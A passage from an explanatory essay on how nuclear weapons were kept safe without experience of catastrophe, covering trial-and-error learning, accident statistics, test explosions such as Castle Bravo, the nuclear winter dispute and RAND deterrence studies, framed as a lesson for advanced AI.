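# How nuclear weapons were kept safe without the experience of a nuclear catastrophe, and what that shows for AI

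## What learning from failure requires, and why nuclear weapons did not allow it

Nuclear weapon safety is the effort to keep nuclear weapons from exploding by accident or through an unauthorized act. Governments also make a larger effort to prevent nuclear war, which here means nuclear-armed states using the weapons on each other. As far as anyone knows, there has never been a nuclear war or an accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonation. Since the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, bombers carrying nuclear weapons have crashed and a missile has exploded in its silo. *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a 2014 paper by Weaver from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, nevertheless reports that no accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonation had occurred.

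Engineers learn to make things safe mostly by studying failures. The people in charge of nuclear weapons had to prevent two kinds of disaster without having seen either. In place of that experience, they relied on test explosions, war games, inquiries into lesser accidents, warheads designed to fail safe, controls on launch and, once testing stopped, computer simulation. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may pose the same difficulty if nobody could survive its worst failures and correct them. Whether the nuclear substitutes were adequate, and whether they would work for AI, depends on what learning from failure ordinarily provides.

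### How trial and error works

Trial-and-error learning means improving a technology by letting failures happen, studying them and correcting their causes. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) describe it as a loop in which regulators set a policy, watch its effects, correct what went wrong, then watch and correct again. They studied how the United States had regulated toxic chemicals, nuclear power, gene-splicing research and two threats to the atmosphere. They left out military technology, so applying their scheme to weapons goes beyond the cases they tested it on.

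Pesticides are an example of learning from failure working well. Soon after American farmers began using chemical insecticides in the 1870s, beekeepers noticed their bees were dying. Entomologists put a net over a tree with bees inside, sprayed it in the usual way and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s farm advisers were telling growers not to spray until the trees had finished blooming, and orchardists quickly followed the advice.

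Nearly everything about that case was favourable. Morone and Woodhouse argue that trial and error works well only if the effects of errors are bearably mild and intelligible feedback arrives fairly promptly. Their cases suggest that people must be able to both survive and reverse the harm, which rules out the loss of a species or the poisoning of an aquifer that takes centuries to recover. Feedback was too slow for the insecticide DDT, against which persuasive evidence took some twenty-five years to build up, and slower still for lead and asbestos.

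Learning from failure also requires being able to trace an outcome to its cause. If a police department sends out more patrols and crime falls, the cause may be the patrols, the economy or the weather, and a wrong guess will spread a useless tactic to other cities. There also has to be time to correct mistakes. When the US Senate took up chemical regulation in the 1970s, the industry around vinyl chloride, a carcinogen, already accounted for about 1 percent of the country's gross national product. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, traces this problem to David Collingridge, a British scholar, who described how people know too little about a new technology's harms to control it well, and by the time they know enough, too many interests depend on it.

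When these conditions fail, Morone and Woodhouse argue, regulators should change the problem until errors become bearable, and then go on learning from them. They reject giving up on trial and error and calculating everything in advance, because that needs exactly the information that is missing. They found regulators making errors bearable, usually half-deliberately, with five strategies.

Protection against the worst outcome has to come before the other requirements. In the late 1940s, scientists at the Knolls laboratory in New York State wanted to build a large reactor about ten miles from the nearest heavily populated area, and they won approval by proposing to enclose it in a gas-tight steel sphere. This would not work for submarine reactors, because a containment building could not fit in a hull. The crew also could not leave, and the ports were in cities. So the designers tried to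 prevent accidents by using parts built for far worse conditions than they expected and providing a backup for each safety function. A nuclear warhead is much more like a submarine reactor than an enclosed reactor on land, because no building can contain its explosion.

A second strategy is to be cautious about how bad things might be, for instance by designing for the worst credible accident rather than the most likely one. Regulators can also run tests, provoking hazards on a small scale before they occur on a large one. They can set priorities, because nobody can examine sixty thousand commercial chemicals at once. Finally, they can learn from the mishaps that still occur. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania in 1979 led to new rules on operator training, control panels and emergency procedures. Morone and Woodhouse thought regulators carried out this last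 strategy the worst of the five, because they tended to wait for errors when they could have arranged in advance to catch them.

Gene-splicing research came closest to meeting all the requirements. In the 1970s the US National Institutes of Health prohibited six classes of experiment and required containment for all the others. Researchers then tested worst-case scenarios in the laboratory, and as the results proved reassuring, the agency dropped the prohibitions and most of the containment requirements. This worked because researchers could reproduce the hazard and contain it in a laboratory. Reactors were harder to test this way. A meltdown can take many courses, so even several deliberate ones would probably have settled few questions.

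### The price of forbidding trials

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that people who wanted to rule out dangerous errors had not considered what they would lose. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter he wrote days after Three Mile Island, he defended the risks of new technology by arguing that people learn safety from error. First models are rarely reliable and improve as users find the faults, so fewer trials leave more faults in place. If experience is too dangerous to allow, he went on, people have only theory to guide them, and the list of evils that could happen in theory is endless. A society that guards against all of them will use up the resources it needs for the one it failed to imagine.

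Wildavsky did not want to leave everything to recovery after the event, a capacity he called resilience. He wrote that the choice was how to balance it with anticipation. Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of Wildavsky's later book *Searching for Safety*, reports that Wildavsky considered anticipation better only when people can predict what is coming and also know what to do about it. Short found this too generous to trial and error, pointing out that many hazards were discovered through scientific study and careful monitoring rather than through injuries. He also objected that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society and gave little attention to who suffers from other people's errors.

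Wildavsky's case, as Short quotes it, is for sampling the unknown "in small doses" and letting the parts of a system take risks so that the whole stays stable. That is persuasive as long as a small dose exists and the failure stays within the part. By his rule for choosing between the strategies, resilience is the right one for nuclear war, since nobody can predict such a war with confidence. But resilience requires that somebody is left with the means to recover. His argument therefore does not cover nuclear war, though his warning about relying on theory alone still applies in full to everyone who has had to do so.

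Häfele (1973), a German reactor physicist, argued in *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges* that no one could acceptably learn reactor safety by trial and error, because every country is too small for the experiment. Engineers therefore test the pressure vessel, the control rods and the pumps separately. To judge the safety of the whole plant, they have to assume something about how the parts interact. Testing larger assemblies leaves less to assume, but the results also become less general, until a test shows only that one device worked on one day in one place. Some risk always remains that experiments cannot test. Häfele called this "hypotheticality" and thought it explained why arguments about reactor safety never ended.

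Reactor accidents then provided some of the experience he had thought too dangerous to seek. *Social Control of Technological Risks* estimates that radiation from Three Mile Island will cause no deaths. The 1986 fire and meltdown at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, quickly killed about thirty-five people and is projected to cause about 4,000 more early deaths from cancer. Chernobyl was a disaster, but people survived to investigate it and correct the remaining reactors. Nuclear accidents vary widely in scale, whether they involve reactors or weapons.

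### Three levels of nuclear failure

The main parts of a warhead are a core of nuclear material, high explosive, detonators that set off the explosive, and a firing system that supplies the detonators with electrical energy. Early American bombs had a removable core, which crews kept apart from the rest of the weapon until shortly before they meant to use it. Without its core, a bomb cannot produce a nuclear explosion, even if the high explosive goes off. Weaver counts five American weapon accidents in 1950 and more than thirty other accidents and incidents from 1951 to 1960, and he judges that these early ones posed no risk of nuclear detonation.

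In the late 1950s designers moved to the sealed-pit weapon, which leaves the factory with its core already inside the high explosive. It was quicker to use and safer for the people who handled it, but it removed the simplest known safeguard, which was keeping the core separate. Switches and other components now had to keep stray energy away from a fully assembled weapon. Accidents in the removable-core years had caused no nuclear explosion because the core was kept separate, so that record offered little reassurance about the new design.

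The mildest relevant failure is a contamination accident, which damages a weapon and may scatter its plutonium but causes no nuclear explosion. Such accidents have happened, including at Palomares, Spain, in 1966. They are costly and frightening, but they meet the conditions for trial and error fairly well. The harm is local, the feedback is immediate, and investigators can collect the wreckage and work out how each part behaved.

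An unintended detonation, meaning a nuclear explosion of one weapon through accident or unauthorized act, could destroy a city, but a large state would survive it. Officials planned on that assumption. RAND's *The Aftermath of a Single Nuclear Detonation by Accident or Sabotage* examines the political and military consequences that would have to be managed afterwards. Officials also considered how often such a detonation could be tolerated, which nobody does for an event they expect to end the country. Hellman's *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report* describes an official analysis that set an acceptable level of risk by assuming that Americans would tolerate about as many deaths a year from accidental detonations as from hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes. Hellman, a Stanford professor, distances himself from that assumption. The comparison led to numerical limits. An early Defense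 Department study, as Weaver recounts, recommended an upper limit of one accidental explosion in 100,000 years for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 years for the smaller atomic bombs.

An unintended nuclear detonation would have been a catastrophe, but one that people could have investigated afterward. Investigators would have had less wreckage than at Palomares, but they would have had records, witnesses and thousands of similar weapons to take apart. The main doubt is whether it would have remained a single explosion. In a crisis, a government might have mistaken an accident for an attack and retaliated. RAND also considered the possibility that an enemy would set off a weapon and make it look like an American accident.

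Learning from failure does not work for nuclear war. A war that used much of the American and Russian arsenals could cut food production for years and might bring down modern civilization. A small exchange between two states would leave governments and historians to study it, so only a larger war would have no aftermath to learn from. But no one could choose the size of the war in advance, undo it, or repeat it to check what they had learned.

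### Always and never

Military planners wanted every weapon always to work when its use was properly ordered and never to detonate otherwise. The two halves of this always/never demand conflict, because each device that blocks an unwanted explosion is one more part that can break and turn the weapon into a dud. In the late 1950s, Sandia engineers pressed for sensors that would let a missile warhead arm only after it had undergone the motion of a real flight. The Army objected that an extra switch would hurt reliability. Well into the 1980s, according to Weaver, safety improvements that designers considered urgent could wait years, even decades, for approval and money.

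Failures of "always" and "never" are also discovered in different ways. The military can count duds on a test range, but a failure of "never" shows up as a nuclear explosion in the wrong place. Engineers who argued for more safety therefore had to point to an event that had not occurred, while their opponents could cite its absence as proof that current practice was fine. In 1966 a military statement called an accidental nuclear explosion "essentially impossible".

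How much does a clean record prove? Suppose that a weapon has the same chance p of exploding in every accident, and that accidents are independent of one another. Its chance of coming through n accidents without exploding is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a record that clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After thirty accidents without an explosion, the risk per accident could still be as high as about 10%. Lowering this upper bound to one in a million, the limit the United States adopted in 1968, would take about three million accidents without an explosion. At ten accidents a year, that would take 300,000 years.

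The demonstration would also be likely to cause the kind of explosion it was meant to rule out. A weapon with a true risk of exactly one in a million per accident would have a 95% chance of exploding at least once during those three million accidents, and the expected number of explosions would be three. Even a weapon a hundred times safer would have about a 3% chance of exploding during the demonstration.

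The true risk may have been far below the figure the rule gives, which is the largest risk that the record does not exclude. But the rule overstates how much the record shows, because it treats all accidents as repetitions of one trial. A fire, a crash and a lightning strike are different trials, and the count starts again from zero with each new warhead design. Sandia's safety engineers also concluded in the late 1960s, without using the formula, that too few weapons had been through accidents, and the possible accidents were too varied, for the record to support any meaningful probability.

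Counting also discards information, because it treats a weapon that nothing touched and a weapon that only one remaining part kept from exploding as the same successful trial. Bennett, in *Historical Case Study*, argues for examining such close calls one at a time, and lists thirteen in which a nuclear weapon came close to an accidental or unauthorized detonation. Thirteen cases can't establish a probability of one in a million, but they can show an engineer which safeguard failed and what still prevented a detonation.

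## What the 1945 bombings and later test explosions could show

Close calls could not show what would have happened if the last safeguard had failed too. Governments' evidence on that came from the two cities bombed in 1945 and the roughly two thousand test explosions that nuclear-armed states have set off since, more than a thousand of them American. These bombings and tests are the closest anyone has come to direct experience of nuclear war.

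### Hiroshima and Nagasaki

Before the first nuclear test, in New Mexico in July 1945, physicists' forecasts of its power ranged from a dud to 45 kilotons. (A kiloton is the explosive force of a thousand tons of TNT.) Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich (2015) report in *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use* that scientists needed years to settle on 21 kilotons as its actual power. Estimates for the Hiroshima bomb ranged from 6 to 23 kilotons before scientists agreed on about 15.

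Planners expected the blast to do the damage. No one predicted the firestorm at Hiroshima, a fire so intense that its rising hot air pulled in wind from every side, or the "black rain" that carried radioactive soot and dust far from the explosion. Postwar investigators attributed most of the estimated 200,000 casualties to burns rather than the shock wave. The total is uncertain, partly because the bombs destroyed hospitals and population records.

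After the 1945 bombings, teams from the US Strategic Bombing Survey examined the ruins. A letter in Physics Today's *Book Review on Fire* describes survey reports whose writers were annoyed that fire damage made blast damage harder to assess. The letter's author infers that the surveyors had been told to quantify blast. They still recorded the fire damage in detail, so the evidence was available for later use.

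The effects of radiation took much longer to assess. Leukaemia cases among survivors rose within a few years, and extra cases of other cancers have kept appearing for decades. Doctors traced these illnesses to the bombs by following a large group of survivors for the rest of their lives, which is possible only in a country that still has doctors and records.

The evidence from the two cities conflicts even on the subject of fire. The Nagasaki bomb was more powerful, at 21 kilotons, but its fire covered only about a quarter of the area of Hiroshima's. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review by an American scientific committee, lists the suggested reasons: less fuel, gaps that stopped the flames, and hills that shielded buildings from the heat. Researchers in the 1960s estimated that Hiroshima had held 39 kilograms of combustible material per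 square metre and adopted that figure as the minimum for a firestorm. The figure is still used as a threshold, although it rests heavily on an estimate for one city.

As a bomb's yield rises, the reach of its heat grows faster than the reach of its blast. The distance at which blast knocks down a given building grows with the cube root of the yield, while the distance at which the fireball delivers a given amount of heat grows, in clear air, with the square root. A 300-kiloton bomb is twenty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, so its blast radius is about 2.7 times as large (20^(1/3)) and its heat radius about 4.5 times as large (20^(1/2)). Haze and the slower heat pulse of a larger bomb reduce the second figure, but it remains higher than the first.

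Both bombs also exploded high in the air, so the 1945 bombings provided little evidence of how much fallout an explosion at ground level would produce. A ground-level explosion produces far more, according to *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a congressional study available on the Atomic Archive website, because the fireball scoops up soil and makes it radioactive.

Japan could not stop the bombers or retaliate with nuclear weapons, and most of the country could still send help. The bombings therefore could not show when a nuclear-armed government under attack would stop fighting, or how people would live after thousands of warheads had destroyed power stations, ports and hospitals across a continent. Frankel and his co-authors think the effects on such infrastructure are still poorly studied.

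### Castle Bravo and Starfish Prime

Tests let scientists place instruments in advance and change one thing at a time. Scientists could also check whether particular safety features worked, for example whether a warhead would produce almost no nuclear yield if its explosive went off at a single point. About a tenth of US tests were for studying weapon effects. Frankel and colleagues estimate that research on effects took less than 0.5 percent of US spending on nuclear weapons. Scientists made some of the most important findings by accident.

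On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons (a megaton is the energy released by a million tons of TNT), while Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives it as 5 to 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

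The mistake concerned the fuel, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium, which is a heavy form of hydrogen. About 40 percent of the lithium was the isotope lithium-6. When lithium-6 absorbs a neutron, it produces tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. The designers had counted on this reaction, but they assumed that the rest of the lithium, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing. In fact the fast neutrons inside the explosion broke up lithium-7 as well:

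lithium-6 + neutron → helium-4 + tritium

lithium-7 + fast neutron → helium-4 + tritium + neutron

The second reaction supplied tritium that nobody had planned for and left a neutron free to cause more reactions. Rechecking the arithmetic would not have exposed the error, because the calculation omitted the reaction.

Fallout from the 1954 Bravo test spread over 7,000 square miles. It fell on Marshall Islanders, on American servicemen taking part in the tests and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, one of whom died that September. The test harmed islanders and fishermen, but for the designers it was a very efficient form of trial and error, because they saw the result immediately and could correct its cause in the next device.

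The second surprise came from a test in space. On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded Starfish Prime, a 1.4-megaton device, 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and some street lights went out in Honolulu, 800 nautical miles away. Gamma rays from the explosion had knocked electrons out of the air below. As those electrons curved through the Earth's magnetic field, they gave off an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy that can disable electronics over a very wide area.

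Other electrons from the explosion stayed trapped in the radiation belts around the Earth. Telstar 1, the first satellite to relay television, failed after a few months of passing through them, and other satellites failed too. Nobody recognised this damage for months.

Physicists had a satisfactory theory of the pulse within a few years, but the United States had run only five high-altitude tests and could not legally run another to check it. Engineers instead exposed military equipment to artificial pulses and measured what broke. Nobody made a comparable effort for the civilian power grid. In 2009 a commission set up by Congress concluded that a pulse attack could damage the grid for years and eventually kill many people.

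### Fallout and the test ban

Public outcry over Bravo contributed to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Fallout had become a public issue after Bravo exposed the islanders and the fishing crew, and smaller amounts from atmospheric tests were reaching people everywhere. Scientists could measure radioactive strontium in milk and in children's teeth. In the treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, which prevented further high-altitude tests.

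The three governments left underground tests legal because they could not agree on the inspections needed to tell small explosions from earthquakes. American underground testing continued until 1992. Governments could measure fallout from tests, trace it to its source and stop adding to it, which made it far easier to correct than the effects of a war. But the treaty also ended the only direct way to check theories about explosions in the open air.

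### Why planners left out fire

No test could have shown what happens when a modern city burns, because test sites were deserts and atolls with at most a few sample buildings. Even there, observers concentrated on blast rather than fire. Cunningham (2005), reviewing Lynn Eden's book *Whole World on Fire*, repeats the physicist Theodore Postol's complaint that everything around the observers had burned down while they worried about whether a nail had come out of a wall.

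In *City on Fire*, the Stanford scholar Eden (2004) asks why American planners calculated blast damage for half a century but left out fire. She argues that the omission let them demand a far larger arsenal than they needed. Her main example is a 300-kiloton bomb exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon. According to the National Security Archive's summary, fire would destroy almost everything across 40 to 65 square miles, which would mean a radius of 3.6 to 4.5 miles if the area were circular.

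Fire damage would reach two to five times farther than blast damage, according to a passage from Eden's book quoted in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War*. If so, fire would damage four to twenty-five times the area. A planner who counted only blast would then assign several warheads to a district that one could burn down.

Eden's explanation, in Cunningham's account, begins with the American bombing doctrine of the 1930s, which called for destroying specific targets with high explosive. Officers and scientists came to think of bomb damage as blast damage. They hired experts in blast, designed tests to measure it and built their prediction methods on the results. Each step made the next easier, while knowledge of fire remained too limited to use. Eden also found that particular people inside these organisations could change the routine, so she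 did not think it was inevitable.

In his review of Eden's *Whole World on Fire*, Zimmerman accuses her of alleging a conspiracy. He saw instead overworked people doing secret work in agencies that change slowly. He also argues that no reliable way to calculate mass fires existed until the 1980s, so planners had no fire figures to put in their tables. He reads the survey maps of Hiroshima as showing that blast destroyed a much larger area than the firestorm did. By his account, Eden made fire look more important by choosing a ground-level explosion, which weakens the blast.

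That last charge appears to be a mistake. Eden (2005) points out in her reply, *Book Review on Fire*, that her bomb explodes in the air and has three times the yield Zimmerman gave it. His inertia argument is also hard to distinguish from her theory, at least as Cunningham describes it. He even agrees that fire is the main effect of weapons above roughly 100 kilotons.

His point about calculation is harder to dismiss. Frankel and his co-authors also say that planners left out fire because it was hard to quantify, whereas blast damage could be estimated with less detail about the target. The remaining disagreement is over why fire stayed hard to quantify. Fire damage does depend more on weather and on what buildings contain, but blast research received the steady funding, and nobody can know how good fire models would have become with the same support.

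Military planners also had a defensible reason to leave fire out of their damage estimates, since an officer who must be sure of destroying a target will count only the damage he can rely on. But these cautious estimates are far too low when a government uses them to judge how terrible a war would be.

### The nuclear winter dispute

Some effects would appear only after many explosions, and military scientists were slow to think of them. They did not consider damage to the ozone layer until the 1970s, when it came up in a debate about the exhaust of a proposed supersonic airliner. In 1983, Richard Turco and four colleagues, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, raised a much larger concern about smoke when they modelled the fires that would follow a war between the superpowers.

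Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but smoke that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years. It absorbs sunlight there, which warms the surrounding air and leaves the ground dark and cold. The 1983 group predicted twilight at noon and freezing temperatures in summer, a condition soon known as nuclear winter.

How much smoke the fires produce comes down to a multiplication:

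smoke = area burned × fuel per unit area × share of the fuel that burns × smoke per kilogram burned

For suburban fires, the National Academies list the 1983 inputs as 230,000 square kilometres burned, 30 kilograms of fuel per square metre, 50 percent of that fuel consumed, and 3.4 percent of the consumed fuel turned into smoke. Multiplying these gives nearly 120 million tonnes of smoke. City centres, forests and burning oil and gas brought the total to about 225 million tonnes, of which 70 million were soot.

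Larger studies later in the 1980s predicted less extreme temperatures but still found that such a war would cause catastrophic cooling. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes a revival of the research from 2007, when scientists began to model a war between India and Pakistan. One study found that this war would significantly reduce China's rice harvest for a decade. In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that famine could kill more than two billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. Famine estimates start from the amount of soot, so they can be no more reliable than the fire models used to calculate it.

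Those fire models disagree. Brian Toon, who had worked on the 1983 model, and his colleagues assumed in 2019 that a firestorm burns all the available fuel and turns 2 percent of it into soot. The smallest war they modeled put 5 million tonnes of soot into the air. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos instead simulated how the fire would spread, and in 2018 reported at most 3.7 million tonnes from attacks on a hundred Indian and Pakistani cities.

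Toon's figure implies tens of times as much burned fuel as Reisner's. The soot totals look similar only because Reisner's group assumed that all the carbon in the burned fuel became soot, which greatly overstates the amount of soot. According to the National Academies, if the group had used soot measurements from real fires, the war it modeled would probably have had no detectable effect on the global climate.

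| Input in dispute | Values or assumptions in use | Why it is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel per square metre | 100 kg in city centres and 30 kg in suburbs (1983 model); 14 to 21 kg across US cities (1991 inventory) | Buildings and their contents vary widely between and within cities |
| Share of the fuel that burns | All of it in a firestorm, half in a fire that spreads with the wind (Toon) | Concrete rubble can bury fuel and keep it from burning |
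| Soot per kilogram of fuel | 20 g (Toon); 7.7 g in building fires; about 0.5 g in forest fires | Most urban figures come from small experimental fires |
| Type of fire | Most climate studies assume a firestorm after every explosion | Firestorms need dense fuel, light winds and many fires at once |
| Height of the smoke | From a few kilometres up to the stratosphere | Hotter fires and moist air lift smoke higher, while strong winds keep it lower |

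Soot estimates multiply several inputs, so modest disagreements about each one can produce a large difference in the total. Doubling the fuel, doubling the share that burns and assuming 20 grams of soot per kilogram burned instead of 7.7 raises the soot about tenfold. The effect on climate also depends on how high the smoke rises. One group of modellers found negligible effects when smoke rose only 2 to 4 kilometres, and growing effects as fires became more intense.

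American cities average well below 39 kilograms of fuel per square metre, the minimum for a firestorm that researchers inferred from Hiroshima. *The Effects of Nuclear War* reports that some experts thought firestorms unlikely in American or Soviet cities for this reason. But dense city centres hold more fuel than the average, and the evidence for the threshold is weak. The committee thought it unlikely that every explosion would start a mass fire, although many climate studies assume this.

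Other evidence favours the scientists who expect severe cooling. Sunlight can warm smoke and lift it higher after the fire has burned out. After the Australian bushfires of 2019 and 2020, satellites tracked smoke that rose this way from an altitude of 14 kilometres to 30 kilometres between January and March. A fire that sends its smoke only to the edge of the stratosphere could therefore still affect the climate for years.

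Congress had asked for the National Academies study hoping for an authoritative answer. The committee did no modelling of its own, and fallout was outside its remit. It proposed that researchers model wars of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, as well as a single detonation. It judged climate simulation relatively sound, but found that much less was known about how fires behave, how governments would use their weapons and how societies would respond. It declined to estimate the outcome of any particular war.

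According to Ross, scientists largely agree that large amounts of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the planet, but disagree about whether the soot would get there. University researchers tend to expect severe effects, while scientists at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt them. Ross attributes much of this split to institutional interest. Sagan had argued that even a successful first strike would ruin the country that launched it, which is an awkward conclusion for institutions that build the weapons. Interests may explain why people chose their questions, but the soot figures have to be checked separately, and some of them weaken each side's case.

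The committee recommended that research groups run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results, as climate scientists already do. This would show which assumptions cause the disagreement, but not which model is right about a burning modern city, because the models can be checked only against observations of wildfires, oil fires, laboratory burns and the cities that burned in the Second World War. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own assessment in 2027.

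## Deterrence doctrine and war games

Governments had to decide how to prevent a nuclear war while its physical effects remained uncertain. In 1946 the American strategist Bernard Brodie argued that armed forces, which had existed mainly to win wars, would now have to exist mainly to avert them. No general had experience of doing this with nuclear weapons. Much of the thinking passed to civilians, many of them at RAND, a research organisation in California that worked for the US Air Force. They usually asked what a sensible enemy would do and then calculated the result.

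### How deterrence is meant to work

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by convincing the attacker that he would lose more than he gained. Many people in the 1950s thought deterrence was automatic once both sides had nuclear weapons. RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, by the mathematician Albert Wohlstetter, lists Winston Churchill and the leaders of both American parties among those who held some version of this belief. They often cited the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's comparison of the two superpowers to scorpions in a bottle.

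Wohlstetter disagreed, because a bomber destroyed on the ground cannot retaliate. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) goes further, arguing that a large but unprotected force invites the attack it was built to prevent, because the enemy can win by striking first and only by striking first. The enemy is deterred by the part of the force that would survive his strike. Having more and better bombers than the enemy might therefore be neither necessary nor sufficient to deter him.

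The enemy must also believe that the government would use its surviving weapons. That is hard to believe if using them would bring about its own country's destruction, especially over a distant ally or a minor provocation. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) proposed a way around this, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". Instead of threatening to start a nuclear war on purpose, a government can take a step, such as sending troops into a disputed city, that might lead to one whatever either side intends. Such a threat is easier to believe, but it works only if the danger of losing control is real.

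Strategists also had to guess how much risk an enemy would accept. RAND's 1956 study describes a case in which American officers guessed badly. On 26 November 1941, participants in an Army staff conference thought Japan was unlikely to attack because the risk would be too great. Japanese planners had been debating since April whether a raid on Pearl Harbor had a 60 percent or a 40 percent chance of success, and they went ahead with it even though most of them favoured the lower figure.

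### The fear of being struck first

Two governments that want peace may still be in danger if each suspects the other. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether a small initial risk could multiply between rational players because each fears what the other fears. An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Each government can wait or strike. The table gives the value of each outcome to "us", and the other side faces the same values.

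| | They wait | They strike |
|---|---|---|
| We wait | 0 | −100 |
| We strike | −40 | −70 |

Peace is the best outcome for both. Striking first is terrible, because some enemy weapons survive to retaliate, but it is less terrible than being struck while waiting. Let p be the probability that the other side is about to strike. The expected values are:

waiting: −100p

striking: −40(1 − p) − 70p = −40 − 30p

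Striking is the better choice when −40 − 30p is greater than −100p, or when p is above 40/70, about 57 percent. A government that puts the risk at 10 percent will wait.

But the other government may be more nervous. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that it will attack whatever happens, through madness or a false alarm. Suppose there is a further 20 percent chance that it expects its first strike to disarm us almost completely, and so would attack once it saw a 10 percent risk of being attacked. We would then put the risk of attack at 30 percent. If there is another 30 percent chance that it would attack once it saw a 30 percent risk, our estimate rises to 60 percent, and we should strike too. The other side can reason the same way about us, so two calm governments could go to war over an initial risk of 10 percent.

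Now suppose both sides protect their weapons, so that a first strike destroys too few to disarm the other side. Striking first is then worth −90 instead of −40, and a simultaneous exchange −95 instead of −70. Striking is the better choice only when p exceeds 90/95, or about 95 percent, so the nervous governments in the example also wait, and the risk stays at 10 percent.

This is why strategists came to think that the enemy's weapons, as well as their own, should be safe from attack. A government whose weapons can survive an attack also does not have to decide within minutes whether a mysterious explosion is the start of one. In his 1960 article *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling argues that such a force is the best insurance against a war begun by accident, false alarm or mischief.

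Nobody could measure p, or the values in the table, for a real government. The calculation is useful for showing that protecting weapons makes waiting safer, though not by how much. That result depends on leaders responding to danger roughly as the calculation assumes.

### The RAND study of bomber bases

Analysts had more to measure when they studied the bombers. In 1951 the Air Force's headquarters staff asked RAND a set of questions that grew into a study of where to base the planes of Strategic Air Command, which would carry out a nuclear attack. The plan for 1956 involved about 1,600 medium bombers, including reconnaissance versions. These planes could not reach the Soviet Union from America without refuelling. They would wait at 30 American bases and move to about 70 bases overseas once a war began.

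Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, compared four ways of operating the American bomber force. The bombers could fly from overseas bases near the Soviet Union, from overseas bases farther back, from the United States with refuelling in the air, or from the United States with refuelling on the ground abroad. They worked out how each system was affected by the distances from its bases to the targets, to the best points for entering Soviet defences, to American supplies, and to the places from which Soviet bombers could attack. They then assumed a war in which the Soviet Union attacked the bombers during their mission.

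That assumption made the existing plan unworkable. Bases close to Soviet targets were also close to Soviet bombers, and most had too little warning for aircraft to escape. A small number of atomic bombs on these bases could destroy most of the force that had survived at home. Bombers at home were also vulnerable. With the defences planned for 1956, a surprise attack using 120 bombs could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers on American bases. With adequate warning, crews could fly the aircraft away, and losses would fall to less than 20 percent.

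Giving up overseas bases altogether would have cost too much. To destroy 80 percent of a chosen set of Soviet industrial targets, a force refuelled entirely in the air would cost about 3.2 times as much as one refuelled on the ground. The analysts recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using foreign bases mainly for very short refuelling stops.

By the time the full report appeared in April 1954, the Air Force had adopted the refuelling-base idea for some of its medium-bomber wings, and its plans were moving closer to the recommended system. RAND had finished this phase of the work in 1953 and briefed it widely, so the study probably deserves some of the credit. But the growing Soviet stockpile was already pushing planners to revise the old scheme. Some officers also thought Wohlstetter undervalued foreign bases. In 1959 an Air Force general objected in Air & Space Forces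 Magazine's *Overseas Bases in Unlimited War* that the bases were a real threat to an enemy, who would have to destroy them before attacking America. Wohlstetter replied in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* that he considered them indispensable and had examined only one of their functions.

*Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman, 1954) found that the defences it recommended for bombers would be useless against ballistic missiles, which would arrive with almost no warning. Two years later, RAND recommended about fifty more measures, including radar coverage to the south, quicker evacuation, spare airfields and shelters. Together they would cost about 5 percent of planned spending on Strategic Air Command and its defence. The Air Force later kept some armed bombers in the air at all times, which protected them from a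 surprise attack but created a risk that they would crash with their weapons on board.

The base study is good evidence that analysis can expose a weakness before an enemy does. It worked largely because its inputs were ordinary facts, such as fuel costs, radar coverage and the time a crew needs to take off. Test explosions had also shown what a nuclear blast does to parked aircraft. The study could show that the bombers were badly placed without determining whether Soviet leaders would ever have ordered the attack.

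### From massive retaliation to flexible response

Doctrine, the official account of when and how a country would use its weapons, had a weaker basis. In January 1954 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced that the United States would answer aggression with its nuclear forces, at times and places it chose, a policy soon known as massive retaliation. The Eisenhower administration had just ended a conventional war in Korea, and it adopted the policy largely because it did not want to pay for armies large enough to fight more wars like it. The threat was plausible as long as the Soviet Union could do little to the United States in return.

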